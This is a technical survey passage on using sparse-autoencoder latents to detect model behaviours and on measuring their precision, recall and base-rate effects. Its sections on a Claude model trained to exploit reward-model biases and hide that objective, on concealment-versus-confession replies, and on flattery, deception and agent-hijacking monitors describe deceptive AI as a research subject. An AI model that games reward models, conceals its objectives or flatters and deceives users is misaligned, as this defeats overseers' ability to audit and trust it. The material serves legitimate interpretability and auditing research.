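The examples matter at least as much as the score. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2025) searched for latents that indicate whether a model can recall facts about the person or thing in a question. They asked Gemma 2 models for facts about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They labelled a name as known if the model got at least two facts right and as unknown if it got them all wrong, and dropped the names in between.

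They recorded each latent's activation at the last token of the name. Its score for known names was the share of known names on which it fired minus the share of unknown names on which it fired, and its score for unknown names was the reverse. A latent for famous athletes would score well on basketball players, so they calculated the score separately for each of the four types of name and ranked latents by their lowest result. For example, a latent that scores 0.9 on players, films and songs but 0.1 on cities ranks below one that scores 0.6 on all four, even though its average is higher (0.7 against 0.6). They also dropped any latent that fired on more than 2% of random tokens, because it would not be specific to names.

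The highest-ranked latents were mostly in the middle layers. The top latent for unknown names in the smaller model fires on "Michael Joordan", the film "20 Angry Men" and the Beatles song "Turquoise Submarine", while its counterpart for known names fires on the real versions. The researchers also tested 283 songs released after the models' training data ended. The latents for unknown names fired more often on these titles, and those for known names fired less often.

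Taking the minimum removes latents that depend on something found in only one type of example. This rule might have helped the insider-trading search by DeLeeuw and colleagues, whose top latents included one for quantities. That latent would have scored badly on any deception that didn't involve placing an order. But the rule can't remove a confound that all the types share. Known names are presumably more common in the training text than unknown ones, so a latent that responds only to familiar strings of words would also pass, though for names that may be close enough to what the researchers wanted.

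### Refusals and wrong answers

A model that doesn't know a name can refuse to answer or make something up. In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, Kazei (2026) looked for latents that distinguish these outcomes before the model starts its response. Given 784 questions, Qwen3-1.7B answered 235 correctly and 402 incorrectly, and refused the other 147. Kazei recorded the activations at the last token of each prompt and searched a Qwen-Scope dictionary of 32,768 latents.

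Kazei ranked latents in three ways. The first two used a probe, a simple classifier trained on the model's activations to separate refusals from wrong answers, which gave a direction in activation space that pointed towards refusal. In the first, Kazei fed this direction into the autoencoder as if it were an activation vector and noted which latents fired. The second measured how closely each latent's own direction aligned with the probe's. The third used the difference in each latent's average activity between refusals and wrong answers, in units of the activity's spread.

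Latent 2191 was the only one in the top eight of all three lists. This agreement is a little less impressive than it sounds, since two of the rankings start from the same probe and all three depend on the same answers. It was one of a group of latents that fire before refusals, including ones for hedging, official language, polite phrasing and apology. Kazei also reports how often some of them fire, which shows how much the choice of score matters:

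| Latent | Target | Comparison | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedging (4314) | 82% of refusals | 12% of wrong answers | 70 points | 6.8 |
| Official language (17077) | 97% of refusals | 40% of wrong answers | 57 points | 2.4 |
| Refusal opening (2191) | 100% of refusals | 49% of wrong answers | 51 points | 2.0 |
| Award vocabulary | 22% of wrong answers | 1% of correct answers | 21 points | 22 |

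Latent 2191 promotes the word "as", and nearly all the model's refusals begin "As of my knowledge cutoff in 2023". The latent therefore seems to mark a way of starting a sentence more than a decision to refuse, which would help explain why it also fires before half of the wrong answers. All 147 refusals were replies to questions about events after the model's training data ended, so a latent for recent dates could have scored well too.

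Kazei found no comparable latent for wrong answers. The latent that best separated them from correct answers responds to words about winning awards, probably because the model did badly on questions about old Oscar winners. It has the highest ratio in the table but misses 78% of the wrong answers. Kazei suggests that the model attempts an answer by default and lacks the fact, so there may be no special state for a latent to represent. Unlike the refusals, which share an opening, the wrong answers may have nothing in common except being wrong. However, Kazei searched only one dictionary at one layer. That dictionary captured only about half of the variance in these activations, so the model could still represent its errors in the other half.

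### A hidden objective

All of these searches start from a known behaviour, but an auditor who suspects that something is wrong with a model may not know what examples to collect. *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025) reports a test of this situation at Anthropic. The researchers trained Claude 3.5 Haiku on invented documents about reward models, which score a model's answers during training. The documents described 52 supposed biases, such as giving higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate. Further training taught the model to exploit 47 of the biases and to hide that it was doing so. It also began to exploit the other five, which suggests that it had learned a general objective of getting high scores from reward models.

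Four teams then tried to find out what was wrong with the model. One researcher succeeded in 90 minutes using sparse autoencoders. The researcher ran the model on the sentence "The assistant is an AI model that exhibits potentially concerning behaviors" and inspected the latents most active at the full stop. After almost 200 latents, the researcher reached one whose strongest examples were the invented documents. A team that didn't use autoencoders took six hours, and a team with no access to the model's weights or training data failed after more than 70 researcher-hours.

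The full stop was a poor choice of token, because Marks and colleagues found that the latent would have appeared much sooner in the ranking at the word "behaviors". They also found that summing each latent's activation over all tokens generally worked best when the auditor didn't know where to look. For example, in one reply the model needlessly added gold's atomic number to an answer about wedding rings. A latent for the reward-model biases was inactive at the token they had chosen, but ranked 18th out of a million by summed activation.

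An ordinary search for training documents similar in meaning to the same sentence also returned one of the invented documents, in 20th place. That search takes much less compute and doesn't use the audited model. The successful latent may therefore have responded only to the topic of AI models behaving badly. Cases where the document search fails provide better evidence. Latents for the biases were active when the model actually wrote a recipe with chocolate, and even on the marker that opens the assistant's turn. In 100 ordinary conversations, 83 latents fired on that marker more than 90% of the time, including two for the reward-model biases. Finding those two this way required no examples of the hidden behaviour.

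The search needed a suitable dictionary. The autoencoders' training data included the invented documents, at a rate of about one in 10,000, so the dictionaries could learn latents for the biases. The example texts also made the meanings of those latents explicit. Marks and colleagues warn that such methods may work less well when an objective emerges from training data that never states it.

### Concealment and confession

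Other researchers later built an open copy of this model from Llama 3.3 70B. In 2026 an independent researcher used it for a conventional search with matched examples. The data were 3,573 prompts, each with one reply that conceals the objective and one that confesses it. The researcher averaged the model's activations over each reply, fed the average into a public dictionary of 65,536 latents, and compared the resulting latent activations between the two kinds of reply. Forty-three latents differed significantly after Bonferroni correction.

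The differences are small, however. With this many replies, even the lowest *p*-value the researcher lists, about 5 × 10⁻³⁰ for latent 6725, corresponds to a Cohen's *d* of only about 0.27. Latent 53054 has more than three times latent 6725's difference in means but a much higher *p*-value, because its activity varies more. The researcher describes the tests as paired, but the published code treats the groups as independent. One of the five latents listed as significant also misses the threshold.

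The signal vanished when the researcher averaged over the whole conversation instead of the reply. The researcher concluded that the signal is localised to the reply, but dilution alone could explain the result. Both versions of a conversation contain the same prompt, which adds nothing to the difference between them. If the reply makes up 100 of 500 tokens, the difference in average activations shrinks to a fifth. Prompts on different subjects add variation that an unpaired test treats as noise. The published code also cuts off every text after 512 tokens. If the full-conversation version did the same, it would have lost the replies in long conversations.

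As a control, the researcher ran the same replies through the original Llama model, which had no hidden objective:

| Latent | Difference in the trained model | Difference in the original model |
|---|---|---|
| 33404 | 0.0168 | About 0 |
| 6725 | 0.0122 | 0.0015 |
| 53054 | 0.0398 | 0.0200 |
| 57634 | 0.0171 | 0.0283 |

The original model has nothing to conceal, so any difference there must come from the text. The text accounts for half of the difference for latent 53054, which often fires on replies that open with praise such as "That's an excellent question", and for more than all of it for latent 57634, which did not pass the correction. Training did affect latents 33404 and 6725, but 6725 often fires on stock phrases such as "As an AI language model". The code also gives the model only the reply, without the question, so the model is reading an evasive answer rather than evading a question.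 These latents could therefore mark the style of such answers without marking concealment.

### Latents for a whole reply

The concealment study also averaged the activations before encoding them, which is different from averaging the latents' activities. Suppose a latent's value before ReLU is 4 at one token and −2 at each of three others. Its activities are 4, 0, 0 and 0, with a mean of 1. If the researcher averages the activation vectors first, the value before ReLU is −0.5, and the latent doesn't fire. Der and colleagues found that an ordinary dictionary's squared error, relative to the size of the vectors, was 0.162 on single tokens but 0.355 on activations averaged over a whole turn of a conversation.

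Their solution is to train the autoencoder on the averages. For a turn $T$ with $|T|$ tokens, the input is

$$\bar{\mathbf{x}} = \frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{t \in T} \mathbf{x}_t$$

and the rest of the method stays the same. Details that change from token to token, such as the current word, mostly cancel out, while anything present throughout the turn remains. Each turn then has a single set of active latents, however long it is. Der and colleagues trained such a dictionary on the activations of Qwen2.5-7B as it read about 1.6 million replies from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of chatbot conversations. Its error on averages was 0.097.

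In one example, a chatbot replies that the highest number below 100 without the digit 9 is 95. The ordinary dictionary's top latents are about digits and numerical reasoning. The turn-averaged dictionary also has one labelled "Incorrect answers to digit-exclusion number puzzles", which comes closer to describing what the chatbot did. But if chatbots get most of these puzzles wrong, a latent for the puzzles alone would get the same label. To tell whether the latent is for the errors or just the puzzles, a researcher would need to test it on correct answers to the same puzzles.

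A judge model compared lists of latents on how completely they described a reply, and preferred the turn-averaged latents 88% of the time. These latents were less useful for identifying the exact reply among ten texts, with 74% correct against 95% for ordinary latents pooled by maximum.

Der and colleagues also used both dictionaries to search for three kinds of misconduct. They told the model to be evil, to make things up or to flatter the user, and collected contrasting replies under the opposite instructions. After removing latents that fired on more than 20% of ordinary turns, they ranked the rest by the ratio of average activity between the two groups. These latents came top:

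| Behaviour | Turn-averaged dictionary | Ordinary dictionary, summed over tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Evil | "Dismissive, critical, and insulting interpersonal speech toward others" | "Jailbroken AI personas providing harmful, dangerous instructional content" |
| Making things up | "Assistant declining to make predictions about uncertain future events" | "Preposition/conjunction tokens in fabricated factual narrative contexts" |
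| Flattery | "Friendly farewell and closing pleasantries from assistant" | "Harmful jailbroken AI generating dangerous or offensive content" |

Many latents further down the lists are more relevant, such as one for compliments and flattery in sixth place. But the top turn-averaged latent for making things up has a label describing almost the opposite behaviour, so training on whole turns doesn't remove the need to check each candidate.

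The ordinary dictionary's top latent for flattery also ranks second for both evil and making things up. All three sets of positive replies came from a model told to misbehave, so this latent may reflect that instruction rather than any particular kind of misconduct. Comparing the flattering replies with both honest replies and replies written under instructions to misbehave in other ways would show whether the latent has anything to do with flattery.

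## What does a latent's precision measure?

A latent's precision is how often the behaviour is present when the latent fires. A ranking only produces candidates, and a researcher needs to know a candidate's precision to use it as a detector. Precision depends on the test data as well as on the latent, so the same latent can have a precision of 95% in a study and 2% in use because the behaviour is much rarer in use.

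### Four numbers from one table

Kazei's latent for hedging fired on 82% of the model's 147 refusals and 12% of its 402 wrong answers. As counts of answers, that is roughly:

| | Refusals | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Latent fires | 121 | 48 |
| Latent is silent | 26 | 354 |

If the latent is a detector of refusals, the table gives four measures:

- Precision is the share of firings that are correct: 121 out of 169, or 72%.
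- Recall is the share of refusals that the latent catches: 121 out of 147, or 82%.
- The false positive rate is the share of other answers on which it fires: 48 out of 402, or 12%.
- F1 combines precision *P* and recall *R* as 2*PR*/(*P* + *R*), which is 0.77 here. It is low if either of them is low.

Recall alone can be misleading. Kazei's latent for the usual opening of a refusal fired on every refusal, but it also fired on about half of the wrong answers, so its precision was only 43%. F1 combines precision and recall, and *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) uses it to match each human-annotated concept with the latent that detects it best. But F1 doesn't count the negative examples on which a latent correctly doesn't fire, so a latent that fires on everything has an F1 of 0.67 on a set with equal numbers of positive and negative examples.

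Some papers call precision "specificity". Bricken and colleagues call a latent specific if "when the feature is on the context is usually present". In medicine and statistics, specificity usually means one minus the false positive rate. The hedging latent's specificity by that definition is 88%, while its precision is 72%, and the gap widens as the behaviour becomes rarer.

### Threshold, unit and contrast set

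All four numbers depend on how active a latent has to be before it counts as firing. The made-up latent in the previous section had maximum activities of 3, 4, 5, 6 and 7 on deceptive replies and 0, 0, 0, 1 and 4 on honest ones. If any activity above zero counts, it fires on all five deceptive replies and two honest ones, so its precision is 71%. If only activity above 4 counts, its precision rises to 100% but its recall falls to 60%.

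The effect can be much larger in real dictionaries. Jedryszek and Crook (2026), in *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders*, studied latents from a model that predicts protein structure. Proteins are chains of amino acids, so it is easy to check which amino acid a latent fires on. At a threshold of 60% of its maximum activity, a latent for the amino acid glutamine had 65% precision but detected only 0.8% of glutamines. At a threshold of 15%, it detected half of them, but its precision fell to 8%.

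The researcher also has to decide which unit to count. Bricken and colleagues counted tokens when they studied a latent for Arabic script. Their model often splits an Arabic character into two tokens, and the latent typically fires only on the second. The first token then counts as a miss, even though the latent would have missed nothing if they had counted characters.

Larger units tend to raise recall because the latent has more chances to fire, but they also raise the false positive rate. If a latent fires independently on 3% of harmless passages, it will fire at least once in about 46% of harmless 20-passage conversations. The unit also changes what counts as a false positive. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (2026) tests a monitor on 6,282 records of AI agents at work, each made up of many requests and replies. About 45% of the records contain something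 harmful, but only 21% of the requests and replies are harmful. An alert on a harmless reply in a harmful record is a false positive when counting replies, though it helps flag the right record. The study sets its threshold using whole records because a single false alarm can interrupt a legitimate session.

How the researcher combines a latent's activations across tokens also matters. *The SuperActivator Mechanism* (2025) compares several methods, using the latents that best detect each concept. Using only the strongest activations gave the highest F1 on text datasets but did no better than averaging on images.

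Finally, precision depends on the contrast set, meaning the examples without the behaviour. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) measures this for a detector of attacks that take control of an AI agent, and the same arithmetic applies to latents. The detector and the attacks stayed the same, with attacks in 2% of cases, and only the negative examples changed. Precision was 11.7% when all the negatives were ordinary, 7.6% when 27% of them were hard negatives, and 3.9% when all of them were. A precision figure therefore means little unless the study also describes its negative examples.

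### Rare behaviours

Suppose a researcher runs a latent on *N* texts, of which a share *p* show the behaviour. This share is the base rate. If the latent's recall is *r*, it fires on *prN* texts that show the behaviour. If its false positive rate is *f*, it also fires on (1 − *p*)*fN* texts that don't. Precision is the first number divided by the total, and *N* cancels out:

$$\text{precision} = \frac{pr}{pr + (1-p)f}$$

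Take a latent with a recall of 60% and a false positive rate of 3%, and run it on 100,000 texts:

| Base rate | Texts with the behaviour | Correct firings | False positives | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 50,000 | 30,000 | 1,500 | 95% |
| 1 in 100 | 1,000 | 600 | 2,970 | 17% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 100 | 60 | 2,997 | 2% |

The latent's recall and false positive rate are the same in every row. In a study with equal numbers of deceptive and honest replies, its precision would be 95%. If the model deceives its user in one reply out of 1,000, someone checking the flagged replies would read about 50 to find one real case.

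The formula is simpler in terms of odds. The odds that a flagged text shows the behaviour are the odds before the latent fired multiplied by *r*/*f*, the ratio of firing frequencies from the previous section, which is 20 here. At a base rate of 1 in 1,000, the starting odds are 1 to 999, so the latent would need a ratio of 999 to reach even 50% precision. With a recall of 60%, its false positive rate would have to be about 0.06%. To be 95% confident that the rate is that low, a researcher would need to test about 5,000 negative examples and find no false positives.

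Raising this latent's recall to 100% would increase its precision at 1 in 1,000 only from 2% to 3%, whereas cutting its false positives to a tenth would increase it to 17%. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026) gives a similar example of a defence that stops 90% of attacks and wrongly intervenes in 1% of harmless interactions. Its precision is 47.6% when 1% of interactions are attacks. When only 0.1% are attacks, the defence needs a false positive rate of 0.1% to keep about the same precision.

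Test sets usually contain far more of the behaviour than real use does, so *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) warns that a benchmark's F1 is a poor guide to how a monitor will perform once deployed. *PreAct-Bench* (2026) instead measures recall and the false positive rate, then uses the formula above to calculate precision for a chosen base rate. Since the true base rate is seldom known, *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* recommends reporting precision for a range of plausible rates. It also suggests checking only high-stakes decisions, where attacks are more common. A search for deception could similarly concentrate on replies where the model has an incentive to mislead the user.

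A latent with low precision can still be useful. A precision of 2% is 20 times the base rate, which may be enough for choosing texts to give to a more resource-intensive check. But it is too low to justify accusing a model of lying or blocking its answer. The calculation assumes that recall and the false positive rate will be the same in use as in the study, which is often too optimistic.

### From Arabic script to chess

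Bricken and colleagues made an early attempt to measure precision on ordinary text, choosing concepts that a computer can recognise from the characters alone. For each string *s*, they estimated

$$\log \frac{P(s \mid \text{context})}{P(s)}$$

which compares the probability of the string in a particular context, such as Arabic script, with its probability in the data as a whole. A high score means the string probably belongs to that context.

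Arabic script made up only 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the Arabic latent fired. This precision already reflects a realistic base rate, at least for that training text, and implies that the latent fires roughly 3,300 times as often on Arabic tokens as on others, compared with 20 times for the made-up latent above. Precision was much higher when the latent fired strongly, at 98% when its activity was above 5 and 25% when it was barely active.

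The score itself can be wrong. A latent for DNA sequences correlated at 0.8 with the DNA score, which required strings of the letters A, T, C and G. Bricken and colleagues looked at examples where the latent and the score disagreed. In all but two, the latent had correctly fired on DNA that the score missed, for instance because of a space in "TGG AGT". If they had treated the score as the truth, they would have underestimated the latent's precision.

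No such formula exists for flattery or deception, so Templeton and colleagues had a language model grade how well texts matched the description of the Golden Gate Bridge latent. They did the same for three other latents, and in all four cases weaker activations matched the description less well. For example, the latent for transport infrastructure responded weakly to instructions about which holes to use when assembling a machine. They suggest that the model may use weak activations to express uncertainty or related ideas, that the dictionary may separate concepts imperfectly, or that the description may be slightly wrong. They are not very worried, because strong activations affect the model most, and setting weak ones to zero can improve precision without making the reconstruction much worse. However, raising a detector's threshold also makes it miss more cases.

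In board games, latents can also be checked against a known truth, for something more abstract than an alphabet. In *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability*, Karvonen, Wright and colleagues (2024) used models that had learned chess and Othello only from lists of moves. They could work out the position after every move, so they knew whether, say, a knight was on f3 whenever a latent fired. They called a latent high-precision for a board property if the property was present at least 95% of the times the latent fired. They identified these latents in 1,000 games and tested them on another 1,000, so latents that had passed by luck would do worse.

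Individual latents were not very good detectors overall. When Karvonen and colleagues picked the latent with the best F1 for each piece and square, the average was 0.48 in chess and 0.52 in Othello. A latent can have a score like this and still be precise, since 95% precision and 32% recall also give an F1 of 0.48. They could reconstruct the board with an F1 of 0.85 in chess and 0.95 in Othello by predicting a piece whenever any of its high-precision latents fired. Many latents were apparently reliable when they fired but covered only some of the positions.

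*SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) tests sparse autoencoders on artificial activations made from 16,384 known directions. Conditions are close to ideal, because every concept is a direction, as the theory behind sparse autoencoders assumes. The best type of autoencoder still reached an average F1 of only about 0.88. Letting more latents fire at once raised recall but lowered precision. However, these dictionaries had only 4,096 latents, too few to give every concept its own. This was deliberate, since real dictionaries are probably too small as well.

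### The cases a latent misses

Researchers measure recall less often than precision, mainly because it requires different data. They can estimate precision from texts on which the latent fires, which catalogues already store. To estimate recall, they need examples of the behaviour found without using the latent. If one reply in 1,000 is deceptive, they would have to check about 100,000 random replies to find 100 examples. They could write examples instead, but Templeton and colleagues point out that this is hard to do without bias. They add that a latent may represent something narrower than its description, and so not fire on many texts that fit the description. It is then unclear whether the latent is unreliable or the description is too broad.

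Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, test latents without using descriptions of them. For each latent, they collected 15 excerpts on which it fires, including the ten on which it fires most strongly. They gave these excerpts to GPT-4.1-mini, which wrote ten similar texts. The latent's sensitivity is the share of the new texts on which it fires.

They applied this to a dictionary of about a million latents for Gemma 2 2B. Most latents did well, but some that looked easy to interpret did not. Of the 1,347 latents with an interpretability score of at least 0.9, 82 fired on half of the new texts or fewer, and 23 fired on a fifth or fewer. With only ten texts per latent, some of these low scores will be due to chance. A latent that fires on 70% of similar texts would fire on five or fewer out of ten about 15% of the time.

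The generated texts seem to be fair tests. People compared 62 generated texts on which a latent had failed to fire with excerpts on which it had fired, without knowing which texts were generated. They rated 79% of the 62 texts indistinguishable from the excerpts, compared with 83% for real excerpts.

Average sensitivity fell from 0.92–0.94 in dictionaries of 65,000 latents to 0.85–0.87 in dictionaries of a million. Tian and colleagues found the same trend in seven types of autoencoder. One likely reason is that a more specific latent sometimes fires instead of a general one. The true averages may be lower, because the test excluded latents that fire very rarely or need more context than a short excerpt provides. These exclusions removed 79% of the latents in the million-latent dictionaries.

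In a later study, *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) dispute the role of dictionary size. They examined dictionaries that keep only the *k* most active latents, as Qwen-Scope's do. After paraphrasing texts, they checked whether the same latents still fired. For latents that fire on 0.5% to 5% of samples, average sensitivity in GPT-2 fell from 64.5% to 49.7% as *k* rose from 32 to 128. Making the dictionary four times larger had almost no effect. One latent that was barely in the top 128 fell to 155th place after a paraphrase.

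This doesn't explain the earlier trend, because Tian and colleagues also compared dictionaries with similar numbers of active latents, and the larger ones still did worse. They found that sensitivity rises when more latents are active, which agrees with the artificial data. Differences in method could matter. For example, Huang and colleagues averaged the activations over each text before encoding them, which can change which latents fire. They did find a small drop in Gemma 2 9B, from 67.2% to 64.7%, when the dictionary grew but *k* stayed the same.

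Neither study measures recall for a behaviour. A latent for betrayals in novels could have perfect sensitivity and still miss every lie the model tells. A researcher would need a collection of the model's lies to measure the latent's recall for deception.

### Interpretable latents with low recall

The study of the protein model shows that a latent can pass a test of interpretability while missing nearly everything it appears to represent. Jedryszek and Crook used an intruder test, in which a language model sees five stretches of protein with some amino acids highlighted. In four of them, the latent fires on the highlighted amino acids. The fifth comes from elsewhere, and the language model has to identify it. Of 141 latents, 17 passed, meaning that the language model was right at least half of the time. These four all passed:

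| Amino acid | Precision | Recall | Recall with a lower threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tryptophan | 100% | 97.7% | 100% |
| Tyrosine | 100% | 4.4% | 75% |
| Cysteine | 99% | 4.8% | 13% |
| Glutamic acid | 100% | 0.4% | 4% |

The first two columns of percentages use a threshold of 60% of the latent's maximum activity, and the last uses 30%. Even at the lower threshold, the glutamic acid latent misses 96% of glutamic acid occurrences. The intruder test can't detect these misses because it only checks whether the places where a latent fires have something in common.

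Tests of labels can have the same weakness if they use too many texts with strong activations. Ten of the 17 latents fired on at most 18% of the occurrences of their amino acid, even with the lower threshold. Jedryszek and Crook calculated how well the rule "fires on every instance of this amino acid" would predict the activity of these ten. The median correlation was 0.08 on random stretches of protein. It rose to 0.47 when half of the stretches were those that activated the latent most strongly, although the rule was no more accurate on the rest of the data.

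They also point out that precision and recall swap when a study scores the label instead of the latent. The label "fires on tyrosine" predicts activity at every tyrosine, so the label's precision is the share of tyrosines on which the latent fires. That share is also the latent's recall. High precision for explanations therefore means something different from high precision for latents.

Low recall can also mean that the researcher has chosen too broad a concept. One of the 17 latents fires only on the amino acid histidine, so its precision for histidine is 100%, but its recall is just 0.3%. If the target is instead a particular sequence of three amino acids that is important in some enzymes, the latent's precision falls to 53% but its recall rises to 39% (9 of the 23 copies in the data). Similarly, a latent that catches few of a model's lies could be a fairly good detector of one kind of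 lie, but a researcher would only find this out by labelling the kinds separately.

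## Why does measured precision come out too high?

Even when measured at a realistic base rate, a latent's precision is often higher than it would be in use, for four common reasons. The negative examples may be too easy to tell apart from examples of the behaviour. The researcher may choose and test the latent on the same examples, or may read only the texts on which it fires most strongly. The latent may also respond to words that usually accompany the behaviour rather than to the behaviour itself, which seems to have happened in searches for latents that represent reasoning.

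### Easy negatives

Take an invented latent for deception with a recall of 80%. It fires on 1% of general web text, on 8% of honest text about the same topics as the deceptive examples, and on 45% of honest text that also shares their words, such as "secretly" and "lie". With equal numbers of deceptive and honest texts, its precision depends heavily on which honest texts the researcher picks:

| Honest texts | False positive rate | Calculation | Precision |
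|---|---|---|---|
| General web text | 1% | 0.80 / (0.80 + 0.01) | 99% |
| Same topics | 8% | 0.80 / (0.80 + 0.08) | 91% |
| Same topics and words | 45% | 0.80 / (0.80 + 0.45) | 64% |

A latent that fired at random would get about 50% on any of these sets, so 64% is not much.

In use, the latent would run on a mixture of all three kinds of honest text. Suppose one text in 100 is deceptive, and the honest texts are 90% general, 9% on the same topics and 1% with the same words as well. The latent then fires on 2.07% of honest texts, and the base-rate formula gives a precision of 28%. Testing on general text alone would have given an estimate of 45%, and testing on the hardest texts alone would have given 2%. Reporting a false positive rate for each kind of text is therefore more useful, because other people can combine the rates to suit their own data.

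Searches for complex behaviours often use the easiest kind of negative. To find candidate latents for reasoning, Ma and colleagues followed earlier work and compared general web text with reasoning passages from two collections, one of hard maths problems and one of general questions. These passages differ from web pages in topic, layout and tone as well as in reasoning, so a latent for any of these could rank highly. A latent for reasoning in general should rank highly on both collections, but when they ranked the latents of two Gemma 3 models on each collection separately, only 11 to 32 of the top 100 were on both lists.

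### Choosing and testing on the same examples

Suppose a dictionary has 10,000 latents that each fire on 10% of texts, whether or not the texts show the behaviour. A researcher with 20 positive and 20 negative examples keeps every latent that fires on at least five positives and no negatives. The chance that a given latent passes is

$$\underbrace{\sum_{k=5}^{20}\binom{20}{k}\,0.1^{k}\,0.9^{20-k}}_{\approx\,0.043}\;\times\;\underbrace{0.9^{20}}_{\approx\,0.122}\;\approx\;0.0052$$

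The sum is the chance that a latent fires on at least 5 of the 20 positives, and the other factor is the chance that it fires on none of the 20 negatives. On average, about 52 of the 10,000 latents will pass. Each has a measured precision of 100%, but its true precision on a balanced set is 50%. Searching five layers like this one would produce about 260 such latents.

Picking the highest-scoring latents also overstates the precision of useful ones. If 100 latents each have a true precision of 80% and each fires on ten test examples, about 11 of them will be correct on all ten by chance. A researcher who reports only the best latents will then report a precision of 100% instead of 80%.

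The simplest remedy is to choose latents on one set of examples and measure their precision on another, as Karvonen and colleagues did with their chess games. On 40 new examples, each of the 52 lucky latents would fire on about two positives and two negatives, a precision of only about 50%. The researcher also has to fix the layer, threshold and pooling method before looking at the new set, because choosing the best of several thresholds is another way of picking a lucky result. Another simple check is to shuffle the labels and repeat the search. Any latents that pass do so by luck, so their number is a rough estimate of how many lucky ones are in the real list.

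Testing on new examples doesn't fix the problem of easy negatives if the new examples come from the same source as the old ones. If the positives are maths problems and the negatives are web pages, a latent for maths will separate them in both halves of the data. Holding out a whole topic or type of situation is a better test.

Researchers can also make the statistical test stricter. With 10,000 latents, the Bonferroni correction requires a *p*-value below 0.000005. Under Fisher's exact test, a standard way to compare two such counts, a latent that fires on none of the 20 negatives would then have to fire on at least 14 of the 20 positives. This removes the latents that scored well by chance, but also many good ones. A latent with 60% recall and no false positives would fail three times out of four.

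### Knockoffs

A less strict option is to limit the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of false discoveries in the list. *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (Enkhbayar, 2025) does this using knockoffs, a statistical method.

For each latent, the method generates a fake one, called its knockoff. The fake values follow the same overall pattern as the real ones, including their correlations with other latents, but the method generates them without using the labels. A classifier then learns to predict the labels from the real and fake latents together. It gives each real latent a weight $\beta_j$ and its knockoff a weight $\tilde{\beta}_j$, and the latent's score is the difference in size:

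$$W_j = |\beta_j| - |\tilde{\beta}_j|$$

If a latent has nothing to add, it is as likely to lose to its knockoff as to beat it. The number of strongly negative scores therefore shows roughly how many of the strongly positive ones are due to luck. The method keeps latents that score at least *t*, where *t* is the lowest threshold that satisfies

$$\frac{1 + \#\{j : W_j \le -t\}}{\#\{j : W_j \ge t\}} \le q$$

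Here # means "the number of", and *q* is the false discovery rate that the researcher will accept.

Enkhbayar tried this on Pythia-70M, a very small language model, using 4,096 sentences from film reviews labelled positive or negative. The dictionary had 32,768 latents, but the method requires more examples than latents, so the test covered only the 512 with the highest average activity. With *q* set to 10%, 129 latents passed. The formula implies that at most 11 others had equally strong negative scores.

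Enkhbayar tests whether each latent adds anything to the other 511, and concludes that about 25% of the latents carry information about sentiment and 75% don't. The test doesn't support the 75% claim, because a latent that tracks sentiment can still fail it. If two such latents are near-duplicates, one or both can fail. A latent can also fail because there are too few examples.

The 10% is uncertain too. It is an average over many repetitions, so more than 10% of these 129 could be false. It also requires an accurate model of how the latents behave. Enkhbayar generated the knockoffs from a Gaussian distribution, but a latent's activity is never negative and is often exactly zero. One of the ten highest-scoring latents fired on only 5% of the sentences. A Gaussian fits such a latent poorly, and it is unclear how far this moves the true rate from 10%.

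Two of the paper's figures come from choosing and testing on the same data, which is the problem the method is meant to solve. As evidence that the method works, the paper reports that the selected latents' average score was 5.4 times the average size of the rejected latents' scores. A large gap was inevitable because the method selects latents with high scores. The paper also reports a classifier with 77.4% accuracy, measured on the same sentences used to train it.

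The initial filter would probably discard a latent for a rare behaviour, such as strategic lying, because its average activity would be low. Knockoffs only guard against latents that seem predictive by chance. A latent for the word "wonderful" should still pass a test for positive reviews, since it does help to predict them.

### Reading only the strongest activations

Catalogues show the texts that activate a latent most strongly. As with the Arabic latent, precision is often much higher on those texts than on the other texts that activate it.

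Suppose a latent fires on 1,000 texts in a sample. The behaviour is present in 95 of the 100 texts where the latent fires most strongly and in 180 of the other 900. Someone who reads the top 20 will probably find the behaviour in about 19 and may conclude that the latent has a precision of 95%, but its precision over all 1,000 texts is 27.5%.

The 95% figure is correct for a detector that counts only the top 100. But that detector finds only 95 of the 275 texts with the behaviour, so its recall is about a third of what it would be if any activity counted. It is a mistake to quote the precision of the strong activations together with the recall of all activations.

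A random sample of the texts on which the latent fires avoids this. If strong activations are too rare to show up much in a random sample, the researcher can sample strong and weak activations separately, but then has to weight the results by how common each kind is. In the example, an unweighted average of 95% and 20% would give 57.5%, still twice the true figure.

### Latents chosen by their words

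Several groups have looked for latents that represent the long chains of reasoning some language models write out before they answer. In *How Does Chain of Thought Think?*, Chen, Plaat and van Stein took their latents from small models solving maths problems with and without a prompt to reason step by step.

Galichin, Dontsov and colleagues (2026), in *I Have Covered All the Bases Here*, started with words instead. They compared the reasoning of the model DeepSeek-R1 with ordinary worked solutions to the same problems. From the words that were much more common in the reasoning, they chose ten that suggest doubt, reflection or a change of approach, in the manner of "perhaps" and "alternatively". They then ranked latents by how much of their activity was near these words. In simplified notation, their ReasonScore is

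$$\text{ReasonScore}_i = p_i^{near} H_i^{0.7} - p_i^{far}$$

Here $p_i^{near}$ is latent *i*'s share of all latents' average activity near the ten words, from two tokens before each word to three tokens after it. $p_i^{far}$ is its share everywhere else. $H_i$ measures how evenly the latent responds to the ten words, from 0 if it is active around only one of them to 1 if it is equally active around all ten. For example, a latent with 0.5% of the activity near the words and 0.1% elsewhere scores 0.4% if it responds to all ten equally and −0.1% if it responds to only one.

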